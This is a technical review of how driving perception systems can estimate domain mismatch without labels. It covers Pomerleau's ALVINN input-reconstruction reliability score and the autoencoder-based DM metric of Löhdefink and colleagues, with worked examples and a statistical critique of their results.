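# Self-supervised estimation of domain mismatch for perception systems deployed in new environments

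## What domain mismatch is and why a vehicle needs to notice it

A perception model turns a vehicle's camera images or other sensor readings into a description of the scene, including where the road, other cars and pedestrians are. Engineers train it on hand-labelled images from particular places, seasons and cameras. A domain is the population of inputs produced by one combination of place, season, weather, time of day and sensor. The source domain is the one the model was trained on, and the target domain is the one it is now used in. A difference between the two is a domain shift, and domain mismatch is the measured size of that shift. Nobody labels images while the vehicle is moving, so it has to detect the mismatch without correct answers to compare against.

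Domain mismatch can greatly reduce a network's accuracy. In *Self-Supervised Domain Mismatch Estimation for Autonomous Perception*, Löhdefink, Fehrling and colleagues (2020) trained a network to assign a class to each pixel of a street image, using the Cityscapes collection of images from German cities. On the standard accuracy measure for this task, the network scored 66.7% on Cityscapes images held back from training, but 26.7% on US images from the Berkeley DeepDrive collection. It still assigned a class to every pixel of the US images, and nothing in that output shows that it is less accurate.

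### Segmentation and its score

The network's task was semantic segmentation: assigning a class such as road, car or pedestrian to every pixel. The score is mean intersection over union, or mIoU. For each class *s*, count the pixels that the network rightly gave to the class (true positives, TP), those it wrongly gave to it (false positives, FP), and those that belong to the class but went elsewhere (false negatives, FN). Then average over the set *S* of classes:

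$$\text{mIoU} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S}\frac{TP_s}{TP_s + FP_s + FN_s}$$

Suppose an image has four pixels, three of road and one of pedestrian, and a network labels all four as road. Road has three true positives and one false positive, so its IoU is 3/4. Pedestrian has one false negative and no true positives, so its IoU is 0. The mean, or mIoU, is 37.5%, although three of the four pixels are right. The measure suits driving because it counts each class equally, however few pixels the class fills. For the same reason, it can fall a long way while most of the image is still labelled correctly.

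Cygert, Wróblewski and colleagues (2021), in *Closer Look at the Uncertainty Estimation in Semantic Segmentation under Distributional Shift*, tested the same shift from Cityscapes to Berkeley DeepDrive with a different network. The share of correct pixels fell from 95.5% to 83.9%, and mIoU from 74.1% to 42.8%. They also checked whether the network's confidence matched its accuracy. They sorted pixels into bins by confidence, compared each bin's average confidence with its share of correct pixels, and averaged the gaps. The result, called the expected calibration error, was 1.49 percentage points on the German images and 9.55 on the US images. A rule such as "trust the network when it is 90% sure" would therefore have worked on the German images but been misleading on the US ones. This has proved hard to fix. *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation* (2023) compared a large group of networks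 and found that recent ones were much more accurate under shift but still poorly calibrated when the shift was strong. *DA-Cal* (2026) still lists calibration across domains as an unresolved problem for segmentation.

Four collections of labelled road images serve as stand-ins for domains in much of this work:

- Cityscapes has 2,975 training and 500 validation images from 27 German cities, mostly in daytime and good weather.
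- KITTI comes from a single German city and its surroundings; Löhdefink and colleagues used 200 of its labelled images.
- Berkeley DeepDrive, also known as BDD or BDD100K, has 7,000 training and 1,000 validation images from the US, with rain, snow, night, highways and countryside among them.
- ACDC has 1,600 training and 406 validation images in four adverse conditions: fog, rain, snow and night.

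The size of the loss depends heavily on the network, and the 26.7% came from a light one built to run in real time. In *Spectral Invariant Fusion and Refinement for Domain Generalized Semantic Segmentation*, Bai, Zhuge and colleagues (2026) compare methods designed to handle a change of domain, all trained on Cityscapes. On Berkeley DeepDrive, a method from 2018 scores 48.6%, while their own, from October 2026, scores 67.6%. Their method builds on CLIP and DINOv2, two general-purpose vision models already trained on very large image collections. In *Domain Generalization for Semantic Segmentation*, Schwonberg and Gottschalk (2025) credit such models with much of the recent progress, but still count shifts between real places among the major obstacles for automated vehicles.

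The remaining gap is largest at night. On ACDC, the method of Bai and colleagues scores 83.7% in fog, 75.3% in snow, 74.2% in rain and 57.9% at night. The night score is a big improvement on the 2018 method's 21.2%, but it is still about 26 points below the same network's score in fog. Anyone relying on the network would want to know which of those two levels of accuracy they were getting.

### How domains differ

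Under covariate shift, familiar things look different but the right answers stay the same. The distribution of inputs *p(x)* changes, while *p(y|x)*, the probability of each label given the input, does not. The usual example is a model trained on daytime images and used at night, when pedestrians look different but should still be labelled as pedestrians. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) lists several causes. The sensor may change, as when a camera starts to blur or its mounting works loose. The weather may exceed what the designers planned for, or the training set may have missed conditions that were expensive or dangerous to collect. The owner may also move a car designed for US roads to Britain, where the vehicles, weather and road layouts differ.

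Semantic shift occurs when the input contains kinds of things that were absent from training. *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025) gives the example of a kangaroo in front of a car trained only on city streets. Hodge and colleagues mention a Chinese traffic sign seen by a car developed for Europe. Under covariate shift, the model has the correct class and may still choose it, but a model with no class for kangaroos cannot label one correctly however clear the picture. A vehicle might therefore reasonably slow down for a blurred sign and request help with an unknown one.

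Papers use these terms inconsistently, which makes their results harder to compare. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (2025) treats covariate shift, distributional shift and domain shift as synonyms. Hodge and colleagues use "semantic shift" to also cover changes in how common each class is and in what a label means. Moving to a new place usually involves all of these changes together. Australia, for example, has kangaroos as well as different light.

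### Measuring without labels

Computing an mIoU requires labeled images. Testing a model in a new country therefore means preparing a test vehicle, driving it, and collecting, annotating and evaluating the data. *LanePerf* (Wu, Slieter and colleagues, 2025) describes annotation and evaluation as especially expensive, and as impractical for the images that a fleet of customers' cars collects every day. This is why there is interest in label-free performance estimation, which means predicting a model's accuracy on new, unlabeled data.

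One way to estimate domain mismatch is self-supervision, which means training or testing a model on a task whose correct answer comes from the input itself. For example, a program can rotate an image by 90 degrees and have a network predict the rotation. Because the program applied the rotation, the correct answer is available in any country and any weather. Another example is an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a much smaller set of numbers and then tries to reproduce the input from them. A program can compute the error immediately by comparing the output with the original. An autoencoder trained only on German streets learns to compress those scenes, and the hope is that it will reproduce other scenes less accurately. A component that computes such a score while the car drives is called a monitor, and the network whose reliability is in question is called the monitored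 model.

One weakness is that copying an image and understanding it are different tasks, so either can fail without the other. For example, a model may easily copy a uniformly grey picture that is impossible to segment.

Researchers often judge a monitor by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the monitor scores a randomly chosen shifted input above a randomly chosen familiar one. Suppose two familiar images score 1 and 4 and two shifted images score 3 and 5. The shifted image scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Perfect separation gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. A common monitor, which measures how far an input's internal features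 lie from those of the training images, reached an AUROC of 0.537. The classifier had never needed to tell cats from dogs, so its features for the two overlapped. An AUROC measures how well a monitor separates familiar inputs from shifted ones, but not how well it separates right answers from wrong ones, and it doesn't provide an alarm threshold.

### Unusual, changed or wrong

Someone who asks whether a model is "out of its domain" may be asking whether this input is unusual, whether the whole environment has changed, or whether the model is now wrong, and each of these can be true without the other two.

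Suppose a lorry with a life-size photograph of a beach on its side passes on a street the car drives every day. The image resembles nothing in the training set, but the network may well label the lorry correctly. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) reports that visibly brightening small photographs of animals and vehicles reduced a classifier's accuracy from 93.7% to 80.4%. A monitor that rejected all the brightened pictures would have discarded about four correct answers for every wrong one.

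An environment can differ from the training data even when no single image looks unusual. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) point out in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* that engineers train on shuffled images from many trips in all weathers, while a car on any one trip will probably meet only one kind of weather. After an hour of steady rain, every frame may resemble something in the training set, but the stream as a whole is very different from the training mixture. Detecting this kind of change therefore takes a batch of images. The model may still perform well. Löhdefink and colleagues found that a network trained on the varied Berkeley DeepDrive images lost only about five points of mIoU on Cityscapes.

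A model can also be wrong on a familiar street on a clear day. The Cityscapes network scored 66.7% in its home domain, so it makes many errors that measuring unfamiliarity would not be expected to catch. Guérin and colleagues tested this limit by simulating a perfect novelty detector, one that rejects every image of an unknown class and accepts everything else. In more than half of 18 experiments, it still let through over 7% of the classifier's errors, and the share was larger for covariate shift. The experiments used small images from standard classification sets rather than road scenes, and the exact share depends on how many shifted images the test mixes in with familiar ones. But whatever the mix, detecting unfamiliar images will not catch every error if the model also makes mistakes on familiar ones.

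A model's own uncertainty does not reliably indicate domain mismatch. Li and colleagues describe a classifier trained only on cars and trucks that confidently labels a dog a truck because the dog shares a feature that distinguishes trucks from cars. Conversely, a model can be very uncertain about a familiar but ambiguous image.

A mismatch score computed over a batch measures whether the environment has changed, but the people in the car need to know whether the model is wrong. Only experiments can show how closely the score tracks the model's errors, and the result can differ between networks.

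### What a vehicle can do with a warning

Sinha and colleagues group the possible responses to a mismatch by timescale. Within seconds, a vehicle can slow down, hand over to a human, or fall back on a simpler way of operating. A car's last resort is to stop somewhere safe, and *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (2025) suggests vacant road shoulders. Over a whole trip, the system can distinguish occasional errors, which it may be able to tolerate, from steady degradation, such as when a model trained on daytime images is used at night. It can also avoid conditions it handles badly. Over months, engineers can retrain the model on images the fleet has recorded. A fleet collects far more data than anyone can store or label, and serious failures are too rare to be the only trigger for saving it, so a mismatch score also helps engineers choose what to keep.

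Hodge and colleagues add that engineers may have to revise the safety argument and the operational design domain, the conditions in which a driving system is declared able to operate. They also warn against assuming that unfamiliar conditions are unsafe, since a system can handle something new. Errors also vary in severity. In an example from Sinha and colleagues, a delivery drone that overlooks a distant bird is in much less danger than one that overlooks a nearby tree.

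All the immediate responses need time. At 100 km/h a car covers about 28 metres a second, so it travels about 280 metres while a monitor gathers ten seconds of images to judge the environment. That delay may be short enough for dusk but is far too long for a tunnel entrance. Using fewer images would give an earlier warning, but a single unusual lorry can more easily skew the result from a small batch. In their investigation of Tesla's visibility detector, US regulators are examining the related question of whether the system recognises and responds to conditions in which its cameras see poorly.

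A monitor also has to keep false alarms rare. A camera that takes ten frames a second produces 36,000 in an hour, so a monitor that wrongly flags one familiar frame in a thousand would raise 36 false alarms an hour. Guérin and colleagues describe a trade-off between availability, which false alarms reduce, and safety, which missed errors reduce. In a car, false alarms can reduce safety too. A driver who has taken over needlessly a dozen times has some reason to ignore the next request. Sinha and colleagues also caution that a fallback must not create hazards of its own, and a needless stop on a motorway shoulder can do that.

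## A 1992 driving network that reconstructed its own input

In the early 1990s, a small neural network called ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network) steered a converted Chevy van at Carnegie Mellon University. Its builder, Dean Pomerleau, wanted a way to tell when to trust its steering. In *Input Reconstruction Reliability Estimation*, he described making the network reproduce the camera image as well as steer. If the copy was poor, the steering was probably poor too.

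### The network and its training

ALVINN's input was a camera image shrunk to 30 rows by 32 columns, or 960 brightness values. These fed four hidden units, which each computed a weighted sum of all 960 values and passed it through an S-shaped function. The hidden units fed a row of 30 output units, which represented steering directions from a sharp left turn to a sharp right turn. The position of the "hill" of activity along this row determined the network's steering direction.

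The first version, from 1988, was larger, with 1,217 inputs and 29 hidden units. Pomerleau trained it on 1,200 simulated road images (*ALVINN*). For his doctoral thesis, *Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance* (1992), he tried networks with up to 70 hidden units and found that units beyond the fourth mostly duplicated the others.

By then Pomerleau was training the network on real roads. A person drove for about three minutes, over a quarter to half a mile, while the network learned to match the person's steering on several hundred images. Because a competent driver stays in the middle of the road, these images included no examples of how to recover from drifting. Pomerleau describes the solution in *Neural Network Vision for Robot Driving*. Software made 14 shifted and rotated copies of each image, as if the van were elsewhere on the road, and calculated the correct steering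 direction for each.

Three minutes of driving exposes a network to very few conditions. One network learned on a dirt road with a ditch on the right. It drove that road well in the same direction but swerved from side to side in the opposite direction, because it had learned to steer largely by the ditch, which was now on the left.

To estimate reliability, Pomerleau added a second set of 960 output units, the encoder output array, connected to the same hidden units. Each unit learned to reproduce the brightness of the matching input pixel, so this part of the training needed no labels. The network learned to steer and to reconstruct its input at the same time. On a new road, one pass produced both a steering direction and a reconstructed image.

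### The reliability score

The score is the correlation coefficient between the input image *I* and the reconstruction *R*:

$$\rho(I,R) = \frac{\overline{IR} - \bar{I}\,\bar{R}}{\sigma_I\,\sigma_R}$$

Here $\bar{I}$ and $\bar{R}$ are the mean brightnesses of the two images, $\overline{IR}$ is the mean of their pixel-by-pixel product, and $\sigma_I$ and $\sigma_R$ are their standard deviations. A ρ of 1 means the two images have the same pattern of light and dark, and 0 means their patterns are unrelated. Pomerleau defined the reconstruction error as 1 − ρ.

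Pomerleau compared the input image and its reconstruction using correlation, which ignores differences in their mean and variance. Such differences can occur even when the scene is familiar, so he rejected the more obvious choice, Euclidean distance (the square root of the summed squared pixel differences).

A strip of four pixels across a road, with dark verges and a bright surface, might have the values 2, 8, 8, 2. If the network returns 1, 4, 4, 1, it has reconstructed the right road at half the brightness. The means are 5 and 2.5, the mean product is 17, and the standard deviations are 3 and 1.5, so ρ = (17 − 12.5)/4.5 = 1 and the reconstruction error is zero. If the network instead returns 5, 8, 5, 2, it has smeared the road to the left. The means are both 5, the mean product is 29.5, and the standard deviations are 3 and about 2.12, so ρ is about 0.71 and the error is about 0.29. Euclidean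 distance ranks the two reconstructions the other way round, giving 5.8 for the dim but correct road and 4.2 for the misplaced one.

The drawback of this property is that a general loss of brightness or contrast, which is part of what happens at dusk, does not change the score if the reconstruction keeps the pattern. The score is also undefined for a perfectly uniform grey image, because the standard deviation is zero.

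### The quarter-mile test

Pomerleau tested the score on a quarter of a mile of road that began as a single-lane path, passed an intersection and became a two-lane street. The network had been trained on one-lane road. He measured steering error at each point as the difference between the curvature of the network's turn and that of a person's. Over the whole route, steering error and reconstruction error had a correlation of 0.92. Both were low on road that resembled the training images and rose at the intersection and on the two-lane street.

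This result is striking, but it comes from one network on one short drive. Much of the correlation may reflect a single event, the change from one lane to two. A score that registered only the number of lanes would probably have correlated well too. Successive images are also nearly identical, so there are far fewer independent cases than images.

The thesis also describes a simpler score, which measures how far the hill of activity across the steering outputs departs from its ideal shape. At a fork, for instance, there may be two hills. For the same network on the same road, this score had a correlation of 0.90 with steering error, almost as high as the 0.92 for reconstruction. With another network on that road it reached 0.87, but its average over several trials and road types was 0.82. Pomerleau reports no such average for reconstruction, and the 0.92 from a single run is probably higher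 than typical.

Reconstruction could reveal unfamiliar features that did not change the shape of the steering output. One network had trained on artificial roads with unbroken lane markings. When Pomerleau gave it an image with a gap in the right-hand marking, its steering output indicated as much confidence as usual. The reconstruction filled in the gap, so subtracting one image from the other showed where the gap was. He suggested that a planning program might recognise such a gap as an exit ramp, though he had not built one that did.

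However, unfamiliar features do not always impair steering. In an earlier version of the method, where reconstruction error had a correlation of 0.76 with steering error, the reconstruction error rose on a left turn sharper than most in the training set, but the network steered correctly. Pomerleau concluded that reconstruction could underestimate a network's reliability, that output shape could overestimate it, and that combining the two might be best.

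### Speed, maps and choosing a network

In the simplest use of the score, the van drove faster when the reconstruction was better. The score also helped locate the van on a rough map. If the map showed an intersection somewhere ahead, a sudden rise in reconstruction error was a good sign that the van had reached it.

The most ambitious use of reconstruction was to choose between networks. Pomerleau trained one network on one-lane roads and another on two-lane roads, and each reconstructed images of its own kind of road well and the other kind badly. The system ran several networks in parallel and followed the one with the highest reliability score. With this method, the van drove on one-, two- and four-lane roads at up to 30 miles per hour.

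Other methods for combining networks at the time used an extra network to weigh them against one another. Adding a new road type could require retraining that extra network, and the weights showed only which network was the best available. A reconstruction score rates each network separately, so if every score is poor, none of the networks suits the road and a new one is needed.

It is hard to say how much driving depended on reconstruction in particular, because the February 1992 thesis reports the same three uses for the output-shape score, one of them on a 400-metre course with three intersections.

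### Why unfamiliar images reconstruct badly

The network's four hidden units form a bottleneck because they cannot carry 960 independent brightness values. To reconstruct the training images well, they have to encode whatever varies most among those images, such as the position of the road, while the output connections supply what stays the same. If an image varies in some other way, the network loses that information at the bottleneck.

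For a simplified network the mathematics is exact. The principal components of a set of images are the directions, in the space of pixel values, along which the images vary most. Pomerleau cites a 1989 proof by Baldi and Hornik that an autoencoder with *N* linear hidden units learns to represent the first *N* principal components of its training set. If the columns of *V* are those components and $\bar{x}$ is the average training image, the reconstruction of an image *x* is

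$$\hat{x} = \bar{x} + VV^{\top}(x - \bar{x})$$

The network keeps the part of *x* that lies along the components and discards the rest, which is the error. Suppose images have two pixels and the training images are (2, 2), (5, 5) and (8, 8), so both pixels are always equally bright. One hidden unit is enough because it only has to store the shared brightness. Given (8, 2), the network returns (5, 5), which is wrong by 3 at each pixel.

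ALVINN's hidden units were not linear, so the proof does not strictly apply. But Pomerleau cites experiments in which autoencoders with S-shaped activation functions learned roughly the same components.

Both the bottleneck and the training to reconstruct the input mattered. Pomerleau showed the effect of the training with two artificial roads in different positions, both of which required driving straight ahead. A network trained only to steer did not have to distinguish them, and an attempt to recover the input from it produced both roads superimposed. Li and colleagues' classifier had the same weakness because its training had never required it to tell cats from dogs. When Pomerleau trained a network to reconstruct its input as well as steer, two of its four hidden units encoded which road was present and had almost no influence on steering.

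### What still holds for large networks

A bottleneck does not guarantee that unfamiliar images reconstruct badly. In the two-pixel example, the network reconstructs (50, 50) perfectly, although it is far brighter than anything in training. Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, prove that every linear autoencoder has inputs like this arbitrarily far from its training data. They also found similar inputs for a non-linear autoencoder with a two-number bottleneck, trained on handwritten 4s, 5s and 7s. Their search produced an image that resembled none of those digits but had a reconstruction error of 0.014, compared with 8.47 for the best-reconstructed training image.

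The researchers deliberately searched for these images, and the problem did not appear in every network they trained. It was worse with ReLU units, which are common in modern networks and whose output can grow without limit. ALVINN's S-shaped units level off, which makes very distant inputs harder to reproduce.

An autoencoder does not always need a bottleneck, either. Yong and Brintrup (2022), in *Do autoencoders need a bottleneck for anomaly detection?*, removed it by widening the middle layer, adding connections that bypass it, or both. The networks did not learn to copy every input perfectly, which is the usual concern about removing the bottleneck. In a test of telling photographs of house numbers from the photographs of objects and animals used in training, the best design with a bottleneck averaged an AUROC of 0.696, and the best design without one averaged 0.849. The gain came from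 the bypass connections, as widening alone made little difference. But when the two image collections were clothing and handwritten digits, the bypass connections made most designs worse.

Narrow training is harder to preserve. Pomerleau considered it as important to the method as the small number of hidden units, and in *Reliability Estimation for Neural Network Based Autonomous Driving* (1994) he still limited his claim for the method to "a restricted class" of networks. A two-lane street will be unfamiliar to a network trained only on one-lane roads. A network trained on many cities has to reproduce far more kinds of scene, which may leave fewer that it reproduces badly. Some larger networks still paired steering with reconstruction. Amini, Schwarting and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Autoencoder for End-to-End Control of Autonomous Driving with Novelty Detection*, used this pairing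 to detect situations for which a deep driving network had too little training.

Pomerleau worried that reconstruction might make the network drive worse, because it forces the hidden units to encode everything in the image, including details irrelevant to steering. He saw no such effect in his tests, but his images may have been unusually favourable. At 30 by 32 pixels, a one-lane road is a large bright patch, so the feature that varied most in the image also determined the steering.

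In *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, Balestriero and LeCun (2024) studied this conflict in a single internal representation that serves both a labelled task and reconstruction. The two needed much the same features for images without a background, but not for more realistic photographs. Balestriero and LeCun filtered small photographs to keep only the components that explained 90% of the variation in pixel values, and a network trained on the result classified 45% of test images correctly. When they instead kept the components that varied least, which explained 20% of the variation, accuracy was 55%. In *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction*, Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) reach a compatible conclusion for linear models. They favour training a network to give similar internal features to altered versions of the same image, without reproducing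 its pixels, when irrelevant features are strong.

Reconstruction is a bigger concern on a city street than it was on a campus path, because buildings, sky and shadows fill most of the picture, while a pedestrian may cover a few dozen pixels. Reconstruction would then compete with the main task for the network's capacity, and the mismatch score would depend mostly on the scenery, so an unusual housefront could raise it more than an unusual pedestrian.

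Pomerleau proposed giving reconstruction its own hidden units if interference between reconstruction and steering became a problem. He left open whether the score would still predict steering errors, since it would then depend on units that played no part in steering. Löhdefink and colleagues went further in 2020, using a separate autoencoder alongside their segmentation network. Other researchers have kept reconstruction tied to the perception network by training a decoder to reconstruct the image from that network's features, while leaving the network itself unchanged.

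## An autoencoder beside a segmentation network: the DM metric

Pomerleau's network used the same four hidden units to steer and to reconstruct the image. Löhdefink and colleagues, at the Technical University of Braunschweig and Volkswagen, instead trained an autoencoder and a segmentation network on the same images, with no connection between the two. The autoencoder therefore cannot make the segmentation worse, and one autoencoder could monitor several perception networks trained on the same images.

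A drawback of using separate networks is that they may learn different features even from the same data, as *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) points out. An image could be unfamiliar to the autoencoder in a way that doesn't affect the segmentation network, or vice versa.

The method has four steps:

1. Run the trained autoencoder on every training image and compute how closely each reconstruction matches the original, as a PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio).
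2. Store a histogram of these PSNRs.
3. While the car drives, build a second histogram from the images it records.
4. Compute the earth mover's distance between the two histograms. The result is the domain mismatch metric, or DM.

### The autoencoder and its error

The autoencoder's design comes from research on image compression. Its encoder halves the height and width of the image four times and then reduces the result to eight channels. A Cityscapes image of 512 by 1,024 pixels contains about 1.57 million colour values, and the encoder turns them into 32 × 64 × 8 = 16,384 numbers, 96 times fewer. Each 16-by-16 block of pixels gets eight numbers, so the encoding keeps the layout of the image, whereas each of ALVINN's hidden units summarised the whole picture. The autoencoder may therefore learn more about typical edges and textures than about what a street looks like as a whole.

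The training is adversarial. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell originals from reconstructions, while the autoencoder learns to make that difficult. The autoencoder minimises a weighted sum of three losses:

$$J = \tfrac{12}{23}J_{\text{pixel}} + \tfrac{10}{23}J_{\text{feature}} + \tfrac{1}{23}J_{\text{adv}}$$

The first is the mean squared pixel error. The second compares the discriminator's internal features for the original and the reconstruction, and the third rewards reconstructions that the discriminator classifies as originals. An adversarial loss can favour details that look convincing but are in the wrong place, which would lower the PSNR. The researchers gave this loss a small weight and used the PSNR on validation images to decide when to stop training.

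PSNR expresses the pixel error on a logarithmic scale, in decibels. For an image with *H* rows, *W* columns and *C* colour channels,

$$\text{PSNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{255^2}{\text{MSE}}, \qquad \text{MSE} = \frac{1}{CHW}\sum_i \lVert x_i - \hat{x}_i\rVert^2$$

where $x_i$ and $\hat{x}_i$ are the original and reconstructed colours of pixel *i*, on a scale from 0 to 255. The square root of the MSE is a typical error per colour value, and it equals 255 × 10^(−PSNR/20). The autoencoder trained on Cityscapes averaged 29.55 dB on its training images, which corresponds to an error of about 8 grey levels out of 255. On the Berkeley DeepDrive training images it averaged 21.01 dB, or about 23 grey levels. A drop of 6 dB doubles the error.

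Unlike Pomerleau's correlation score, PSNR counts a uniform change of brightness as an error. A reconstruction that is ten grey levels too dark everywhere but otherwise perfect has a PSNR of only 28.1 dB.

### Comparing two histograms

The earth mover's distance treats one histogram as piles of earth and asks how little work would reshape it into the other. Work is the amount moved times the distance it moves. If *P* and *Q* are the two histograms, each adding up to 1, and $f_{\mu\nu}$ is the amount moved from bin μ to bin ν, then

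$$\text{DM}(P,Q) = \min_{f}\sum_{\mu,\nu} f_{\mu\nu}\,d_{\mu\nu}$$

where $d_{\mu\nu}$ is the distance between the bins, here in decibels.

Suppose that 10% of the training images have a PSNR of 20 dB, 30% have 21 dB and 60% have 22 dB. On a new road the shares are 50%, 30% and 20%. Moving 40% of the images from 22 dB to 20 dB turns the first histogram into the second with the least total movement, so DM is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 dB.

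All training happens before the car leaves the factory, and the autoencoder needs only the source images for it. Assessing a new domain then takes one pass per image and a comparison of histograms. Löhdefink and colleagues contrast this with maximum mean discrepancy, an established measure of the difference between two sets of data, which requires fitting a new function for every pair of domains.

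### Two experiments on five sets of images

The researchers first trained both networks on Cityscapes, then repeated the experiment with Berkeley DeepDrive. Each time, they tested on the training and validation images of both datasets and on KITTI. The tables show the drop in mIoU relative to the score on the training images.

Trained on Cityscapes:

| Images tested | Mean PSNR | DM | mIoU | Loss of mIoU |
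|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, training | 29.55 dB | 0 dB | 81.2% | 0 points |
| Cityscapes, validation | 28.24 dB | 1.31 dB | 66.7% | 14.5 points |
| Berkeley DeepDrive, validation | 21.26 dB | 8.29 dB | 26.7% | 54.5 points |
| Berkeley DeepDrive, training | 21.01 dB | 8.53 dB | 23.1% | 58.1 points |
| KITTI | 20.13 dB | 9.41 dB | 51.1% | 30.1 points |

Trained on Berkeley DeepDrive:

| Images tested | Mean PSNR | DM | mIoU | Loss of mIoU |
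|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley DeepDrive, training | 25.87 dB | 0 dB | 53.8% | 0 points |
| Berkeley DeepDrive, validation | 25.37 dB | 0.51 dB | 49.0% | 4.8 points |
| Cityscapes, training | 25.18 dB | 0.68 dB | 45.5% | 8.3 points |
| Cityscapes, validation | 25.13 dB | 0.74 dB | 43.9% | 9.9 points |
| KITTI | 22.10 dB | 3.77 dB | 44.1% | 9.7 points |

The results strongly support the method. The segmentation network trained on German streets did very badly on American ones, while the one trained on American streets lost little performance in Germany. DM, computed without labels, was large in the first case and small in the second.

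To measure the agreement, the researchers used Kendall's rank correlation, which looks at every pair of test sets. A pair is concordant if the set with the larger DM also has the larger loss of mIoU, and discordant if the order is reversed. With *K* sets and no ties,

$$\tau = \frac{n_c - n_d}{K(K-1)/2}$$

where $n_c$ and $n_d$ are the numbers of concordant and discordant pairs. Five sets make ten pairs. In the Cityscapes experiment eight are concordant and two discordant, so τ = 0.6. In the Berkeley DeepDrive experiment the counts are nine and one, so τ = 0.8. All three discordant pairs involve KITTI, which the autoencoders reconstructed worst but on which the segmentation networks did comparatively well.

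Five points are too few to establish a correlation of this size. There are 120 ways to order five sets, and if DM had nothing to do with accuracy, all of them would be equally likely. Of these orders, 14 give a τ of at least 0.6 and five give at least 0.8. Doubling these counts for a two-sided test gives probabilities of 23% and 8%, both above the usual 5% limit. Only a perfect order would have passed, at 1.7%. (A one-sided test, which allows only for a positive correlation, gives 4.2% for the second experiment.)

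Even this overstates the agreement, because the five sets are not independent. Two pairs come from the same collections, and the training images are bound to come first on both measures. Excluding the source domain's training images lowers τ to 0.33 in the Cityscapes experiment and 0.67 in the other.

The tables also don't give a way to convert decibels into accuracy. The loss of mIoU per decibel of DM ranges from 2.6 points for KITTI to 13.4 points for the Cityscapes validation images, both in the second experiment. So DM can at best rank domains by how much accuracy the network has lost.

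### What the histogram adds

Löhdefink and colleagues argue that single images are a poor basis for judging a domain, because some will always be unusual. They expected DM to generalise better than the mean PSNR, since DM compares whole distributions and is less sensitive to individual images.

Their tables do not show such an advantage, because DM equals the drop in mean PSNR to within about 0.01 dB in every row. For the Berkeley DeepDrive training images in the first experiment, for example, the drop is 29.55 − 21.01 = 8.54 dB, and DM is 8.53 dB.

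This follows from the mathematics. Let $F_P(k)$ and $F_Q(k)$ be the shares of training images and new images with a PSNR in bin *k* or below, and let *w* be the width of a bin. For histograms along a single line, the earth mover's distance and the drop in the mean are

$$\text{DM} = w\sum_k \lvert F_Q(k) - F_P(k)\rvert, \qquad \bar{P} - \bar{Q} = w\sum_k \bigl(F_Q(k) - F_P(k)\bigr)$$

The two formulas differ only in the absolute value. If the share of images below every PSNR level is at least as large in the new domain as in the training domain, no term is negative and the results are identical. In the three-bin example, the cumulative shares are 10%, 40% and 100% for the training images and 50%, 80% and 100% for the new ones. The mean PSNR falls from 21.5 to 20.7 dB, and this drop of 0.8 dB equals the DM.

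DM exceeds the change in the mean only when the cumulative histograms cross. Suppose every training image has a PSNR of 21 dB, while half the new images have 20 dB and half have 22 dB. The mean is unchanged, but DM is 1 dB. This could happen on a road that alternates between open sky, which is easy to reconstruct, and dense foliage, which is hard. It didn't happen noticeably in the eight comparisons between different sets.

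So as long as the histograms do not cross, one unusual image changes DM by as much as it changes the mean, and the protection against it comes from using a batch. For example, replacing one image in a batch of 100 with one whose PSNR is 10 dB lower changes both DM and the mean by 0.1 dB.

Sämann and Gross (2023), in *Online Out-of-Domain Detection for Automated Driving*, showed how much averaging over batches of images can help. They used simulated streets, with dawn as the source domain and conditions such as fog, rain, winter and night as targets. Their autoencoder reconstructed images from the segmentation network's own features. Most dawn images had a PSNR between 18 and 22 dB and most target images between 13 and 20 dB, so the two groups overlapped. Averaging the PSNR over sequences of 50 images separated them completely. But each sequence came from a single simulated condition, which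 favors averaging more than a drive through patches of sun and shade would.

The smallest batch Löhdefink and colleagues tested was the whole KITTI set of 200 images, and the others ranged from 500 to 7,000. They did not test the smaller batches that a car might use. A small batch from the home domain will differ from the stored histogram by chance alone, so its DM will tend to be higher than a large batch's.

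### The threshold at twice the validation score

The validation images come from the source domain, but the autoencoder did not train on them, so their DM indicates how much mismatch is normal within that domain. Löhdefink and colleagues proposed twice this value as the limit, which gives 2 × 1.31 = 2.62 dB for the Cityscapes autoencoder and 2 × 0.51 = 1.02 dB for the Berkeley DeepDrive one. They expected DM to rank domains by lost accuracy below the limit, and treated input above it as out of domain.

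The experiments hardly test the factor of two. On these images, any factor from about 1.5 to 6.3 would have accepted and rejected the same sets. The researchers proposed the limit after seeing the results, and it excludes KITTI, the source of every discordant pair. Besides the training images, one set remains below the limit in the first experiment and three in the second. Those three are in the right order, but the two Cityscapes sets differ by 0.06 dB, less than 1% in pixel error.

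The Berkeley DeepDrive experiment also contains a case that no threshold on DM could handle well. The segmentation network lost 9.9 points on the Cityscapes validation images and 9.7 on KITTI, but the DM was 0.74 dB for Cityscapes, which is inside the limit, and 3.77 dB for KITTI, which is far outside it. The monitor therefore either raised a false alarm on KITTI or missed a loss on Cityscapes, depending on whether a loss of that size is acceptable.

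Löhdefink and colleagues attribute the KITTI result to reconstruction being more sensitive than segmentation to a change of domain, so that the PSNR collapses before the mIoU does. This would be useful in a safety monitor, since the warning would come early. KITTI fits the explanation because its German scenes resemble those of Cityscapes, but its images have a different shape and resolution, and a segmentation network may tolerate such differences better than an autoencoder.

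The evidence for a general rule is weaker. The experiments compare fixed datasets and do not follow a gradual change, such as nightfall, that could show which measure degrades first. On Cityscapes, the network trained on Berkeley DeepDrive lost as much accuracy as it did on KITTI, but the PSNR barely changed.

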